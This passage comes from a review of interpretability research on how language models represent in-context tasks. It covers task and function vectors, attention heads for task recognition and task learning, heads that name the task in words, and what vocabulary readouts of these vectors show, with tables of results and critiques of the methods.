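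They compared tasks that draw on knowledge from training, such as naming capitals, with categorisation tasks whose rule the model can infer only from several examples. One such prompt is "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is", where 1 means the word has more than five letters.

Zheng and colleagues tested the global vector by copying it into a prompt without examples, and the local vectors by copying all of them into a prompt with the same number of examples but random answers. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, the local vectors worked best at layers 6–10 and the global vector at layers 12–15. They conclude that in knowledge tasks the local vectors converge into a global one in later layers, though these are still in the middle of the network, and that in categorisation tasks the local vectors stay separate.

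The table gives results for LLaMA-7B. The global vector is averaged over many prompts, while the local vectors come from a single prompt. All vector results are from the best layer. Randomly guessing 0 or 1 would give 0.50 on the first four tasks.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Global vector | Local vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| String longer than five (simple strings) | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| String longer than five (random characters) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
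| Digit of at least 5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Second coordinate at least the first (8 examples) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Antonyms | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Capitals | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Languages | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Religions | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Local vectors do better than the global vector on all four categorisation tasks, but their lead is sometimes small, and the model doesn't perform these tasks very well even with real examples. There are also clear exceptions in other models. In Vicuna-7B, for example, the global vector scored 0.80 on the coordinate task, while the local vectors and the full prompt each scored 0.57. It is therefore safer to treat the absence of a global vector as a tendency than as a property of all categorisation tasks.

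Deleting information shows the difference between the two tasks more clearly. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the states at the answers with zeros, accuracy on capitals held up until they had zeroed every answer, while accuracy on categorisation fell gradually with each one. One would expect this if a single country–capital pair is enough to reveal the task, but a categorisation threshold depends on all the examples.

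They also removed the directions that encode the length of each example's string. This hurt performance on the length task in the early layers. From about layer 13 of 32, it made little difference, and the categories 0 and 1 remained easy to tell apart. By then the model seems to have replaced the exact length with something closer to the rule.

The evidence for convergence is weaker. It rests mainly on the order of the layers in which the two kinds of vector work best and on a measure of how much the output depends on attention between tokens. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the local vectors within a prompt, accuracy on all five knowledge tasks dropped to zero in LLaMA-7B. Vectors that had converged on one shared representation should still work when averaged. Perhaps each vector still contains its own answer, so averaging mixes answers such as "Beijing" and "Tokyo" into a vector that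 is useless as an example.

### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

Sentiment classification has fixed labels, so to answer correctly the model must restrict itself to "positive" and "negative" and choose the right one for the review. Pan and colleagues named these abilities task recognition and task learning in 2023, after experiments that changed the labels in prompts. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for each.

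An existing method uses direct logit attribution to assign a head to task recognition if it raises the total logit of all labels, or to task learning if it raises the logit of the correct label. The first criterion depends on the exact labels in the prompt, so a head that raises "positive" and "negative" may score poorly if the same task uses "favourable" and "unfavourable". The second ignores competition between labels, so a head that raises both equally scores well without helping the model choose between them.

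Yang and colleagues replace these criteria with a method they call Task Subspace Logit Attribution. Let a be a head's output at the last token, and let w_y be the row of the unembedding that belongs to label y. The matrix W has these label vectors as its columns. For the correct label y*, the two scores are:

```
P        = W (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ

TR score = ‖P a‖

TL score = mean over wrong labels y′ of [ a · (w_y* − w_y′) ] / ‖P a‖
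```

P projects a vector onto the span of the label vectors, which is the set of all vectors made by adding and scaling them. For two labels, the span is a plane. The task recognition (TR) score is the length of the part of the head's output that lies in this plane. The task learning (TL) score measures how far that part points from the wrong labels towards the correct one. The rest of the output is perpendicular to both label vectors and has no direct effect on either logit.

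A toy model with three dimensions shows the difference. The vector for "positive" is (2, 1, 0) and the vector for "negative" is (2, −1, 0), so they span the plane of the first two dimensions. The correct answer is "positive".

| Head | Output a | Change in "positive" | Change in "negative" | TR score | TL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 1) | +6 | +6 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 4) | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
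| C | (−3, 0, 1) | −6 | −6 | 3 | 0 |

Plain attribution would rank head A first for both abilities, because A raises the labels most in total and raises the correct label most. But A doesn't distinguish between the labels at all, and the new scores separate it from head B, which does.

The span should also cover labels that the prompt doesn't use. If "favourable" lies close to the plane of "positive" and "negative", as related words tend to in the unembedding, a head can keep a high TR score when the labels change. To test this, Yang and colleagues found recognition heads using the original sentiment labels, then removed them in prompts that used new labels. In five of six models, removing the heads found with their method did more damage than removing those found with plain attribution.

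Plain attribution also failed to find separate task learning heads in Llama3-8B. The heads it identified overlapped heavily with the new method's recognition heads, and removing them didn't make the model guess among the labels.

The new scores also have problems. Head C pushes down both labels, yet its TR score equals head A's because the score measures a length, which has no sign. The TR score also grows with the size of a head's output, so a head that writes a long vector can score highly even if most of that vector lies outside the plane. The TL score doesn't depend on the output's size, so a head with almost no effect on the logits can rank near the top if its output points in the right direction. Yang and colleagues reduce the role of chance by adding up the scores over 50 prompts, so a head must favour the correct answer repeatedly to rank highly.

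The TR score comes with a mathematical guarantee that if a large enough share of a head's output lies in the label span, the head probably projects more strongly onto that span than onto any of a given number of random spans. In Llama3-8B, where vectors have 4,096 dimensions, on average only about 0.05% (2/4,096) of a random vector's squared length would lie in a given plane. But the guarantee assumes that the alternatives point in random directions, and the unembedding vectors of real words do not.

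### Recognition heads lie deeper

Yang and colleagues applied the scores to seven classification datasets, using prompts with eight examples. They treated the top 3% of heads on each score, about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama3-8B, as recognition heads or task learning heads. For comparison, they selected the top 3% of induction heads. The table gives the average layer of each group and that layer's depth as a share of the network.

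| Model | Layers | Recognition heads | Task learning heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 26.2 (82%) | 16.9 (53%) | 16.7 (52%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32 | 26.1 (81%) | 16.9 (53%) | 16.7 (52%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 28 | 23.0 (82%) | 14.5 (52%) | 15.7 (56%) |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 24.9 (89%) | 19.1 (68%) | 18.6 (66%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 56.8 (89%) | 46.3 (72%) | 44.1 (69%) |
| Yi-34B | 60 | 47.2 (79%) | 36.6 (61%) | 38.2 (64%) |

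A model can learn a task before recognising it because both terms describe logits. Yang and colleagues tracked learning through the layers as the gap between the correct label and the wrong ones, and recognition as the gap between the highest label and the highest word that isn't a label. The correct label moved ahead of the wrong ones after only a few layers, while the labels overtook the other words much later.

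In the film prompt, the logits in a middle layer might be 1 for "negative", −1 for "positive" and 5 for "the". The correct label already has a higher logit than the wrong one, but the model would still output "the". Near the end, the logits might be 8, 6 and 2. The gap between the labels is still 2, but the late layers have raised both above the rest of the vocabulary.

"Task recognition" in this sense is therefore much narrower than identifying the task. Classifiers can tell tasks apart in the middle of the network, long before the label words become the top predictions. The late heads translate the task into its permitted answers.

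The scores may account for part of the depth difference. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and if head outputs grow with it, the TR score will favour late heads while the TL score won't. Both scores also measure only what a head writes along the label vectors, so they would miss an earlier head that writes task information in another direction, which later layers convert into "positive" and "negative". The two gaps support the depth result without depending on how heads are ranked, but they also read the model's state through the unembedding.

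Recognition heads also attend more to the examples' labels than task learning heads or random heads do, while task learning heads attend mainly to the new query. This division makes sense because the labels show which answers are possible, but the correct answer depends on the query.

Recognition heads also overlap with induction heads far more than they would by chance. The top 10% of induction heads rank on average in about the top 20% for recognition, but only in the top 50% for task learning. Removing induction heads had almost the same effect as removing recognition heads. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who found that removing induction heads hardly affected larger models if their function-vector heads stayed intact.

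Differences in definition could explain much of this. Yang and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it attends strongly from the final colon to the labels of the examples. Many function-vector heads would meet that criterion, since they too attend mainly to the examples' answers. Removing "induction heads" in this broad sense may remove the same heads that Yin and Steinhardt kept.

### What happens without these heads

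To separate the two abilities in the model's output, Yang and colleagues recorded the share of answers that were any of the allowed labels, right or wrong. They call it the TR ratio:

```
TR ratio = (number of answers in the label space) / (number of prompts)
```

Accuracy cannot exceed this share. If a model always chose at random among the labels, the ratio would be 100% and average accuracy on the seven datasets would be about 40%.

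In Llama3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the ratio from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the top 3% of task learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but the ratio by only about 10%. The model still gave a label in most cases, but more often the wrong one. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed anywhere from 1% to 10% of the heads.

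They then changed the prompts to disable one ability at a time. Scrambling the letters of the example texts, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI", left the labels readable but destroyed the connection between text and label. Removing task learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing recognition heads was as harmful as before. They also swapped the labels, so that "negative" stood after good reviews. With these prompts, removing task learning heads improved accuracy, which suggests that the heads had been pushing the model towards an answer that counted as wrong.

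For the other half of the test, they left the texts intact and replaced the labels with digits, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". Removing the recognition heads they had found with the original labels now had little effect, but removing task learning heads still did damage. The model was still classifying sentiment, so if the recognition heads represented that task as such, removing them should have done damage with either set of labels. The "task identity" in these heads therefore seems to concern the words for the answers.

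Yet the same heads often matter for different tasks. Without the recognition heads found on SST-2, a set of film reviews, the three Llama models scored close to zero on a second set of film reviews and on two datasets with the labels "true" and "false", one of which also allows "maybe". Scores fell less on TREC, where the labels are question types such as "location". Similar labels can't fully explain the difference, because scores also fell less on SNLI, which uses "true", "maybe" and "false" too.

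A prompt that combined capitals with antonyms gave a similar result. It paired "Germany, quick" with "Berlin" and an antonym of "quick". Removing the task recognition heads for one half of the answer also harmed the other half, although city names and adjectives have little in common. Removing the task learning heads for one half hardly affected the other. Across all heads, the TR scores for the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.30 for the TL scores.

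Yang and colleagues infer that one set of recognition heads tracks many label spaces, while each task has its own task learning heads. This is hard to reconcile with the digits, which the shared heads should handle too. Output length may again be a factor, because a head that writes long vectors will have a high TR score for almost any set of labels, and removing it may disturb almost any task. The experiments used random heads as the control, which doesn't rule this out. Heads with equally long outputs outside the label span would be a better control.

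### Adding the heads' outputs

Yang and colleagues also built a function vector from each group of heads, using 50 few-shot prompts. They added each vector halfway through the network (layer 16 of 32 in Llama3-8B) while the model processed prompts without examples. The vector from the recognition heads raised accuracy to the few-shot level, while the one from the task learning heads had a weaker effect. In the two Qwen models, the two vectors worked equally well, which Yang and colleagues attribute to those models' better performance without any vector.

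They see this as evidence that a model without examples fails mainly because it doesn't recognise the task. Averaging over prompts may also disadvantage task learning heads, because it cancels the contrast between the labels and keeps what they share. The heads could still be highly useful on individual prompts even if the averaged vector is weak.

The researchers added each group of heads' outputs from a single prompt to an earlier hidden state of the same prompt to see how the outputs changed it. The recognition heads turned the state towards the label plane. The task learning heads hardly changed the state's angle to the plane but turned it towards the correct label within the plane. When the researchers removed the top three recognition heads from every layer, the states no longer moved gradually towards the plane.

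Recognition is unusually important in all seven datasets because each has a fixed list of labels, and any answer outside the list is wrong. Yang and colleagues also tested a task without such a list, asking the models to write a positive or negative film review of at most 30 words. Vectors from task learning heads worked better on this task than those from recognition heads, which often led to generic sentences loosely connected with reviews. Yi-34B was an exception, as steering lowered its ratings.

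ChatGPT-4o gave each of these texts a single rating from 0 to 10 for whether it was a film review at all and whether it had the requested sentiment. A higher rating therefore doesn't show that the vector improved the match between request and sentiment, since more coherent reviews would also raise it. The result also held in a harder test with book reviews, where the requested sentiments included "captivating", "anticlimactic" and "wrenching".

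Yang and colleagues still needed a set of label words to find the heads. For the film reviews, which have no fixed answers, they used the unembedding vectors of "positive" and "negative".

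## Which words do task vectors promote?

Most published readouts of task vectors contain words that could be answers, such as city names for a task about capitals. Some also contain words that name the task, format tokens, or fragments with no evident meaning. The mix depends on both the model and the task. A vector built to have the same top words as a working task vector usually doesn't work. The clearest task names come from individual attention heads, most of which are not the heads that make up function vectors.

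"Promote" here means only that a word ranks near the top of the vector's readout. The table gives one example of each kind of token, drawn from Hendel and colleagues' task vectors and Todd and colleagues' function vectors.

| Kind of token | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the task | Previous letter of the alphabet (LLaMA 13B) | "alphabet", "preceding" |
| Possible answer | Past tense (function vector) | "received", "answered" |
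| Format token | English to German (function vector) | a line-drawing character, a phonetic stress mark |
| Fragment | "-ing" forms (LLaMA 13B) | "cin", "uld", "berto" |

The format tokens are easy to mistake for fragments because many tokenisers store unusual characters as bytes. In the raw list, the line-drawing character appears as "âĶľ" and the stress mark as "ËĪ".

The kinds also overlap. A single letter is a possible answer when the task is to name the previous letter, but it means little when the task is to name a capital. "English" describes the task of translating from French into English, and as an English word it could also be an answer. Sorting a list requires already knowing the task, which makes it easy to see connections that the list alone would not suggest.

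### The same tasks in three models

Hendel and colleagues published lists of 20 tokens for four tasks in three models, all extracted in the same way. The table shows the first five tokens of each list.

| Task | LLaMA 13B | Pythia 12B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous letter | e, y, unknown, alphabet, preceding | r, b, a, d, m | b, c, v, g, s |
| French to English | Mason, gram, immer, Santi, latin | in, and, m, d, a | other, name, the, true, is |
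| Verb to "-ing" form | cin, thats, gram, Lorenzo, cian | in, t, m, r, a | getting, storing, working, moving, playing |
| Country to capital | Paris, its, capital, central, Conc | the, in, a, C, N | London, Paris, New, West, Berlin |

GPT-J's lists consist largely of possible answers. All 20 tokens for the "-ing" task are "-ing" forms. The list for capitals includes London, Tokyo and Vienna, but also Chicago and Philadelphia, which suggests that the vector promotes cities in general. "New", "West" and "San" are probably the first words of place names, since a readout ranks single tokens and can only show the start of a longer answer. The translation list is harder to judge because any English word could be an answer. Common words such as "money", "heart" and "public" could be on it as possible answers or merely because they are frequent.

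The task names that made these lists well known appear in LLaMA 13B's lists, but not prominently. For translation, "English" is ninth and "translate" sixteenth, below "Mason" and "Santi". Several odd tokens can't identify a task because they recur in lists for unrelated tasks: "Conc" appears for translation and capitals, "Isabel" for capitals and "-ing" forms, and "cin" for "-ing" forms and the previous letter. They may come from the part that all few-shot vectors share, in which case subtracting the average vector over many tasks should remove them from the readout.

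In Pythia 12B, the lists are mostly single letters and words like "the" and "in". Hendel and colleagues underlined the tokens they considered descriptive of the task, and in Pythia's list for "-ing" forms they underlined "action", "current" and "simple". These words are plausibly related to the task, which starts from verbs in the present simple, but few readers would guess the task from a list that also contains "t", "m" and "the". A blind test, in which people match lists to tasks, would measure more fairly how readable the vectors are.

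The readability of a vector's list also doesn't match how well the vector works. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for "-ing" forms has the least readable of the four lists, but it reached 96% accuracy, the same as examples in the prompt. The vector for the previous letter has both "alphabet" and "preceding" in its top five but was much less accurate than examples in the prompt. Pythia's vector for "-ing" forms reached 86%, compared with 96%. Four tasks are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation, but they show that a readable list doesn't guarantee an effective vector.

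The models may differ partly because the best layer for extracting a vector could be closer to the output in one model than in another.

### What function vectors contain

Todd and colleagues published the top five tokens for 18 function vectors, and most of the lists consist of possible answers to the task. The vector for plurals gives "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", the one for products and their makers gives "Microsoft", "Motorola" and "Samsung", and the one for athletes gives five sports. Sometimes the answers share only their form, as in the list for capitalising words, which contains "Vanilla", "Copy" and "Adapter".

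The list for currencies contains "Japanese", "Chinese", "Arabic", "Russian" and "American", but no currencies. This makes some sense if the answers are names like "Bahamian Dollar", which begin with a nationality. Someone who saw only the list would probably guess that the task was about languages or nationalities.

For antonyms, the top tokens are "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". Some of these could be answers, but together they suggest reversal, which comes close to describing the task. The synonym list includes "adjective", "noun" and "slang", words one would expect in a dictionary entry.

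The three translation vectors share most of their tokens. Todd and colleagues describe the English-to-French list as nonsense, but some tokens in the three lists would fit a bilingual dictionary. The French and Spanish lists contain "masc", which could be short for "masculine", and the German list contains the stress mark that dictionaries use to show pronunciation. The vectors have to distinguish French, German and Spanish from one another, but nothing in the lists does so, even if this reading is right.

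Sentiment classification has one of the cleanest lists: "positive" and "negative", each with and without a preceding space, and then "neutral". The film reviews in the dataset have only two labels, so "neutral" suggests that the vector encodes sentiment labels more generally. Yet this vector, like the one for athletes' sports, had little effect at any layer when Todd and colleagues added it to GPT-J in prompts without examples. A vector can therefore promote the right set of answers without making the model choose among them.

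### Are the top words enough?

If a function vector works by promoting certain words, any other vector that promotes the same words by the same amounts should work too. Todd and colleagues tested this by building such vectors. They turned the original vector v into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, kept its top k tokens, and used numerical optimisation to find a new vector with the same readout:

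```
Q    = softmax( W_U · Norm(v) )
Q_k  = Q restricted to its k most probable tokens, rescaled to add up to 1
v̂_k  = the vector whose readout has the lowest cross-entropy with Q_k
```

Cross-entropy measures mismatch and is lowest when the two distributions are equal. If Q gave four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then Q_2 would give the first two about 0.57 and 0.43 and the others zero. Todd and colleagues built one copy from the top 100 tokens and another from all 50,000 or so. Both fitted almost perfectly, with a KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) of at most 0.0145.

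They then added each vector to the model in prompts without examples. The table shows accuracy.

| Task | Original vector | Copy of top 100 tokens | Copy of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

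On four of the six tasks, the copy of the top 100 tokens scored about 5%, close to GPT-J's average without any vector. It did better on capitals and plurals. For capitals, promoting city names may be a large part of the task, because the query already contains the country and the later layers only have to connect it to the right city.

For French, the top tokens looked like nonsense, and a copy of the top 100 was useless. But a copy of the whole distribution recovered nearly all of the original's accuracy. Most of the useful information in this readout must therefore be in the scores of thousands of lower-ranked tokens, which tables of top tokens leave out.

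The full copies' lower scores don't prove that the original vector contains information that is absent from its complete readout. In GPT-J, a vector has 4,096 numbers and its readout has about 50,000 logits, so an exact match would normally force the copy to equal the original, except in length and average value, which the normalisation before the unembedding removes. The full copies must therefore have failed either because they had the wrong length or because the small remaining mismatch mattered. Some directions barely affect any logit, so the optimisation can get them wrong and still match the readout closely, although later layers may depend on them.

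The copies of the top 100 tokens have a different problem. Their target gives every other token a probability of zero, so the optimisation must push down tens of thousands of tokens that the original vector treats differently. Each copy therefore lacks some of the original's information and adds something new, either of which could explain its failure. The test still undermines the usual way of reading these lists, because a researcher who looks at the top words sees even less than the copy preserves.

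The result for capitals is also puzzling, because matching more tokens made the copy worse. Those two scores varied widely between repetitions, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 percentage points, so a larger experiment might not show the same order.

Todd and colleagues also argue from logic that a function vector can't simply shift one word to another. Suppose that adding a fixed vector a to the embedding of a word gave the embedding of its antonym. Then

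```
big   + a = small
small + a = big
```

Adding the two equations gives 2a = 0, so a would have to be zero. The same reasoning applies to any task that loops back to its start. Yet when Todd and colleagues added their vector for the next item in a sequence after layer 9 of GPT-J's 28, the model answered "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". The later layers must have combined the vector with the query in a more complicated way than addition.

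### Why would the readout contain answers?

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, use a much simpler model to explain the answer words. Their transformer performs linear regression and has no MLPs and no softmax in its attention. Each example pairs an input x_i with an output y_i = W x_i, and the matrix W changes from prompt to prompt. A blank token between input and output replaces the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold".

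Every state in this model has two halves, one for inputs and one for outputs. Dong and colleagues analysed the points at which training can settle because the gradient of the loss is zero. They found a family of such points at which the state of an arrow contains a weighted sum of the examples:

```
input half   = α₁ (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ... + βₙxₙ)
output half  = α₂ (β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + ... + βₙyₙ)
```

The β are the weights of the examples, and α₁ and α₂ scale the two halves. When Dong and colleagues trained such models, the learned matrices had the predicted structure. They conjecture that a task vector in a real language model likewise acts as a single example blended from the examples in the prompt.

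The model gives its answer by reading only the output half of the last state. If one reads a task vector in the same way, the inputs drop out and a blend of the example outputs remains. Suppose the examples have the answers "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo", with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The score of any token is then

```
score(token) = 0.5 · sim(token, Paris) + 0.3 · sim(token, Rome) + 0.2 · sim(token, Tokyo)
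```

where sim is the dot product of the token's unembedding row with each answer's vector. The three answers score highly because each resembles itself. "Madrid" also scores highly if it is similar to all three, even though it never appeared in the prompt. This would produce lists very like GPT-J's, and Dong and colleagues note that the effect is particularly strong in that model.

If this account is right, answers from the example prompts should rank above other possible answers. Adler and colleagues found this for capitals but not for past tenses. The account may hold only for some tasks, or the blend may be so even that individual answers no longer stand out.

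The account explains task names less well. "Opposite", for example, is not one of the answers in the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night", and there is no obvious reason why a blend of "cold", "down" and "night" should resemble it. Words like "alphabet" and "translate" also need another explanation.

Nor can the simplest version of the model explain how task vectors produce different answers. With one attention layer and one blended example (x̄, ȳ), its prediction for a new input x is, up to a constant,

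```
ŷ = (x̄ · x) ȳ
```

The expression in brackets is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector ȳ. A model like this could not output "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. In a real language model, the later layers look up the answer. The linear model therefore explains the readout but not how the vector performs the task.

Dong and colleagues used this limitation to test their conjecture. A single blended example should do badly when a task runs in both directions, such as translating English words into French and French words into English in the same prompt. In Pythia 12B, task vectors without examples reached 42% on such tasks, compared with 62–85% on four other groups of tasks. But the model also did worse on these tasks with ordinary prompts containing four examples, scoring 58% compared with 72–89% on the others, so the vector's weakness explains only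 part of the gap.

Dong and colleagues also infer from the answer words that real language models keep inputs and outputs in separate parts of the hidden state. The lists are consistent with this separation but don't establish it, because a vector that represented only the category "city" would promote the same words.

### Attention heads that name the task

Task names are much easier to find in the outputs of single heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied task recognition heads, looked for them in 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They wanted to know why accuracy depends so much on a prompt's wording. For antonyms in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy could differ by a factor of four between wordings.

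They call a head a lexical task head if its output describes the task in words, and identify such heads in three steps:

1. For each of 17 tasks, write a list of descriptive terms. The list for antonyms includes "opposite", "opposing" and "reverse".
2. Project the head's output onto the vocabulary for many prompts. A prompt counts as a match if at least one of the top ten tokens is on the list.
3. Accept the head if at least 10% of the prompts in a given style match. The two styles are instructions and examples.

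The table shows outputs of two heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

| Head | Task | Prompt style | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 25 | Country to capital | Instruction | "cities", "towns" |
| Layer 16, head 25 | Country to capital | Examples | "cities", "towns" |
| Layer 16, head 25 | Product to producer | Instruction | "companies", "firms" |
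| Layer 16, head 25 | Park to country | Instruction | "countries", "nations" |
| Layer 13, head 22 | Antonyms | Instruction | "opposite", "reverse" |
| Layer 13, head 22 | Plurals | Examples | "multiple", "extended" |

The same head promotes different words for different tasks, rather than always promoting "cities". The lists also contain translations, such as the Chinese word for "city" and the Vietnamese word for "reverse", even though the prompts are in English. This makes it less likely that the heads are just copying words from the instruction.

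On average, the two prompt styles shared 73% of their lexical task heads for a given task. Davidson and colleagues found far less overlap between the two styles for function-vector heads, but they used a ranking of fixed length, while the 73% figure includes all heads that pass a threshold.

Yang and colleagues found little overlap between their lexical task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the top 20 function-vector heads. The function-vector method selects heads by their effect on the answer, while the lexical task head method uses the readout alone. This may explain why task names are rare among the top words of function vectors.

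### Do these heads affect the answer?

Yang and colleagues tested the heads' effects separately, because the definition doesn't cover them. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that stated or demonstrated a task, scaled the averages, and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect on the target task, even though the two tasks share some heads.

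The scaling factor makes these figures harder to interpret. A head's output may have little effect at its normal strength and a much larger effect when a researcher scales it up, so a recovery of 90% doesn't mean that the heads normally contribute that much. Yang and colleagues conclude that lexical task heads are only part of how models represent tasks, and that their importance varies.

The task name seems to help other heads find the answer. Yang and colleagues identified retrieval heads, whose readouts contain the correct answer, such as "Tokyo". When they strengthened the lexical task heads in prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and each raised that answer's logit further. On this interpretation, "cities" narrows down what the model retrieves about Japan, which could otherwise include "Japanese" or "kimonos".

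The heads were also more active when the model was more accurate. On 14 of the 17 tasks, adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy and increased either the number of active lexical task heads or the size of their outputs. Ambiguous examples lowered accuracy and made the heads for the intended task less active. In a task about products and their makers, the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could refer to either a producer or a country. Prompts with this pair activated the heads for producers less and those for countries more, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge" for the fictional car "Bluesmobile".

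Yang and colleagues found attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promote the word "Python" and amplified them while the model was working on JavaScript problems. With a moderate scaling factor, the model produced Python code 90% of the time. With a larger one, it just repeated the word "Python". The same output can therefore act as an instruction to later layers when amplified moderately and as a prediction of the next word when amplified more.

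### How strict is the definition?

The threshold for a lexical task head looks very low. A head can qualify even if nine of its top ten tokens are irrelevant and nine out of ten prompts fail to match. Some of the published examples are weak. On a synonym prompt, one head's top five tokens were "synonym" and four fragments, including "kop" and "atis". On a prompt about landmarks, another head promoted "country" alongside "loven", "ibar" and "subplot".

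Pure chance is still an unlikely explanation. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. With 20 terms on the list and ten tokens drawn at random, the probability of a match would be roughly

```
10 × 20 / 128,000 ≈ 0.16%
```

per prompt, far below the required 10%. But a head's top tokens are not random draws. A head that responds to geography might write "country" for many prompts about places, whether or not the task is to name a country. To estimate how often this happens, one could apply each list to prompts for other tasks on similar subjects, for instance by looking for currency terms in prompts about capitals.

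Some matches may also come from copying. The prompt "The capital city of Japan is" contains two words from the list for capitals, so a head that repeats part of the instruction could qualify. Prompts with examples don't contain those words, so heads found with both kinds of prompt are more convincing than heads found only with instructions.

The definition of a description matters even more than the threshold. For 11 of the 17 tasks, the terms mostly name the type or language of the answer, such as "city", "country", "company", "instrument" or "French". Only the lists for antonyms, synonyms and the next or previous item clearly describe a relation between input and answer. A head that writes "cities" could also do so if the task were to name a country's largest city. It would then represent the answer's category, much as GPT-J's lists of cities do.

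Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are rules of thumb and that the choice of terms is subjective. Raising the required number of matching tokens or prompts leaves fewer heads. When they had several large language models write the lists of terms instead, they found comparable heads, so the result doesn't depend on one group's choice of words, though it could still depend on the choice of tasks, all of which have short, familiar names. A search for readable outputs will also miss any head that represents the task in another form, so the study can't establish what share of a model's task information is available in words.

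## Why might a late-layer readout fill with sentiment or polarity words?

Polarity words, such as "good", "negative" and "wrong", mark one end of an evaluative or yes/no scale. They appear in some published readouts, but no study seems to have shown that late-layer task vectors promote them in general. They may appear because the task's answers are polarity words, or because averaging favours tasks with few possible answers. Sentiment words may also fill the list because their unembedding vectors are close together. The model may first classify the input as "positive" or "negative" and then convert the result into another label, or it may represent good and bad regardless of the task.

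Many tasks produce no sentiment or polarity words. *Label-free steering* (2026) follows the readout of a vector that steers Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Through the first 61% of the network, the top tokens are noise. "Solve" and "solving" appear at about 70% depth, the command that draws a box around a final answer at 86–89%, and "Therefore", "Thus" and "First" in the final layers. All of these are used in writing out a solution. A second vector, trained with labelled data, shared no top tokens with the first at any of four depths. It gave "simplify" at one depth and noise at the others, so the top tokens depend on how researchers obtain the vector as well as on the task.

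### Answers, formats and subject matter

A late readout for the film prompt should contain "positive" and "negative" because they are the allowed answers. GPT-J's function vector for sentiment promotes "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and the late task recognition heads promote whichever labels the prompt allows. In the linear model of Dong and colleagues, reading out a task vector also gives a blend of the example answers.

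Sentiment and polarity words are very common answers in research on in-context learning. Yang and colleagues identified task recognition heads using seven datasets. Two have the labels "positive" and "negative", and three have "true" and "false", sometimes with "maybe". An average over all seven would probably promote polarity words, but this would reflect the choice of datasets more than the model.

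Yes/no words can also come from the answer format. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) examines LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes images as well as text, by switching off groups of neurons and recording which tokens this weakens most. Neurons specific to a retrieval task had mainly supported "Yes", "True" and "Match". These words indicate a yes-or-no answer, not a judgement that something is good or bad. The evidence is a set of single illustrative cases, so it shows only that such readouts can occur.

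A task's subject matter can also fill the readout with sentiment words, even when the labels play no part. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) takes the change that sentiment fine-tuning makes to a classifier's weights and projects it onto the vocabulary. The vector for the label "NEGATIVE" gives "lame", "incompetent" and some swear words, which are words that reviewers use in bad reviews rather than names for the class. The vector for "POSITIVE" gives "passions" and fragments such as "yssey" and "etts". The classifier has to recognise both positive and negative sentiment, but someone who saw these lists might conclude that it represents only negative sentiment.

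*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar contrast in steering vectors derived from fine-tuned models. At layer 22, the vector from a model that learned to behave safely promotes many caution-related words in English and other languages. The researchers inspected the top ten tokens in layers 20 to 29 by hand and found readable lists for both safe and risky behaviour in many layers. Vectors for their other tasks did not appear interpretable.

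Researchers tend to print the lists that make sense, so if evaluative tasks give readable lists more often than other tasks, polarity words will be overrepresented in the published examples. Counting polarity words automatically could exaggerate the pattern further. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the top 100 tokens in the layer-32 readout of a vector for a behaviour called "malicious fish" included ten about poison or fish. Many sentiment lexicons would count "poison" as negative, but here it is part of the behaviour's topic.

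The antonym vector in GPT-J is a less obvious case, because its list includes "wrong" and "negate" even though the task isn't about sentiment. Both words fit the idea of reversal, and many familiar antonym pairs, such as "good" and "bad", are evaluative. A general preference for polarity words therefore isn't needed to explain this list either.

### What averaging does to small label sets

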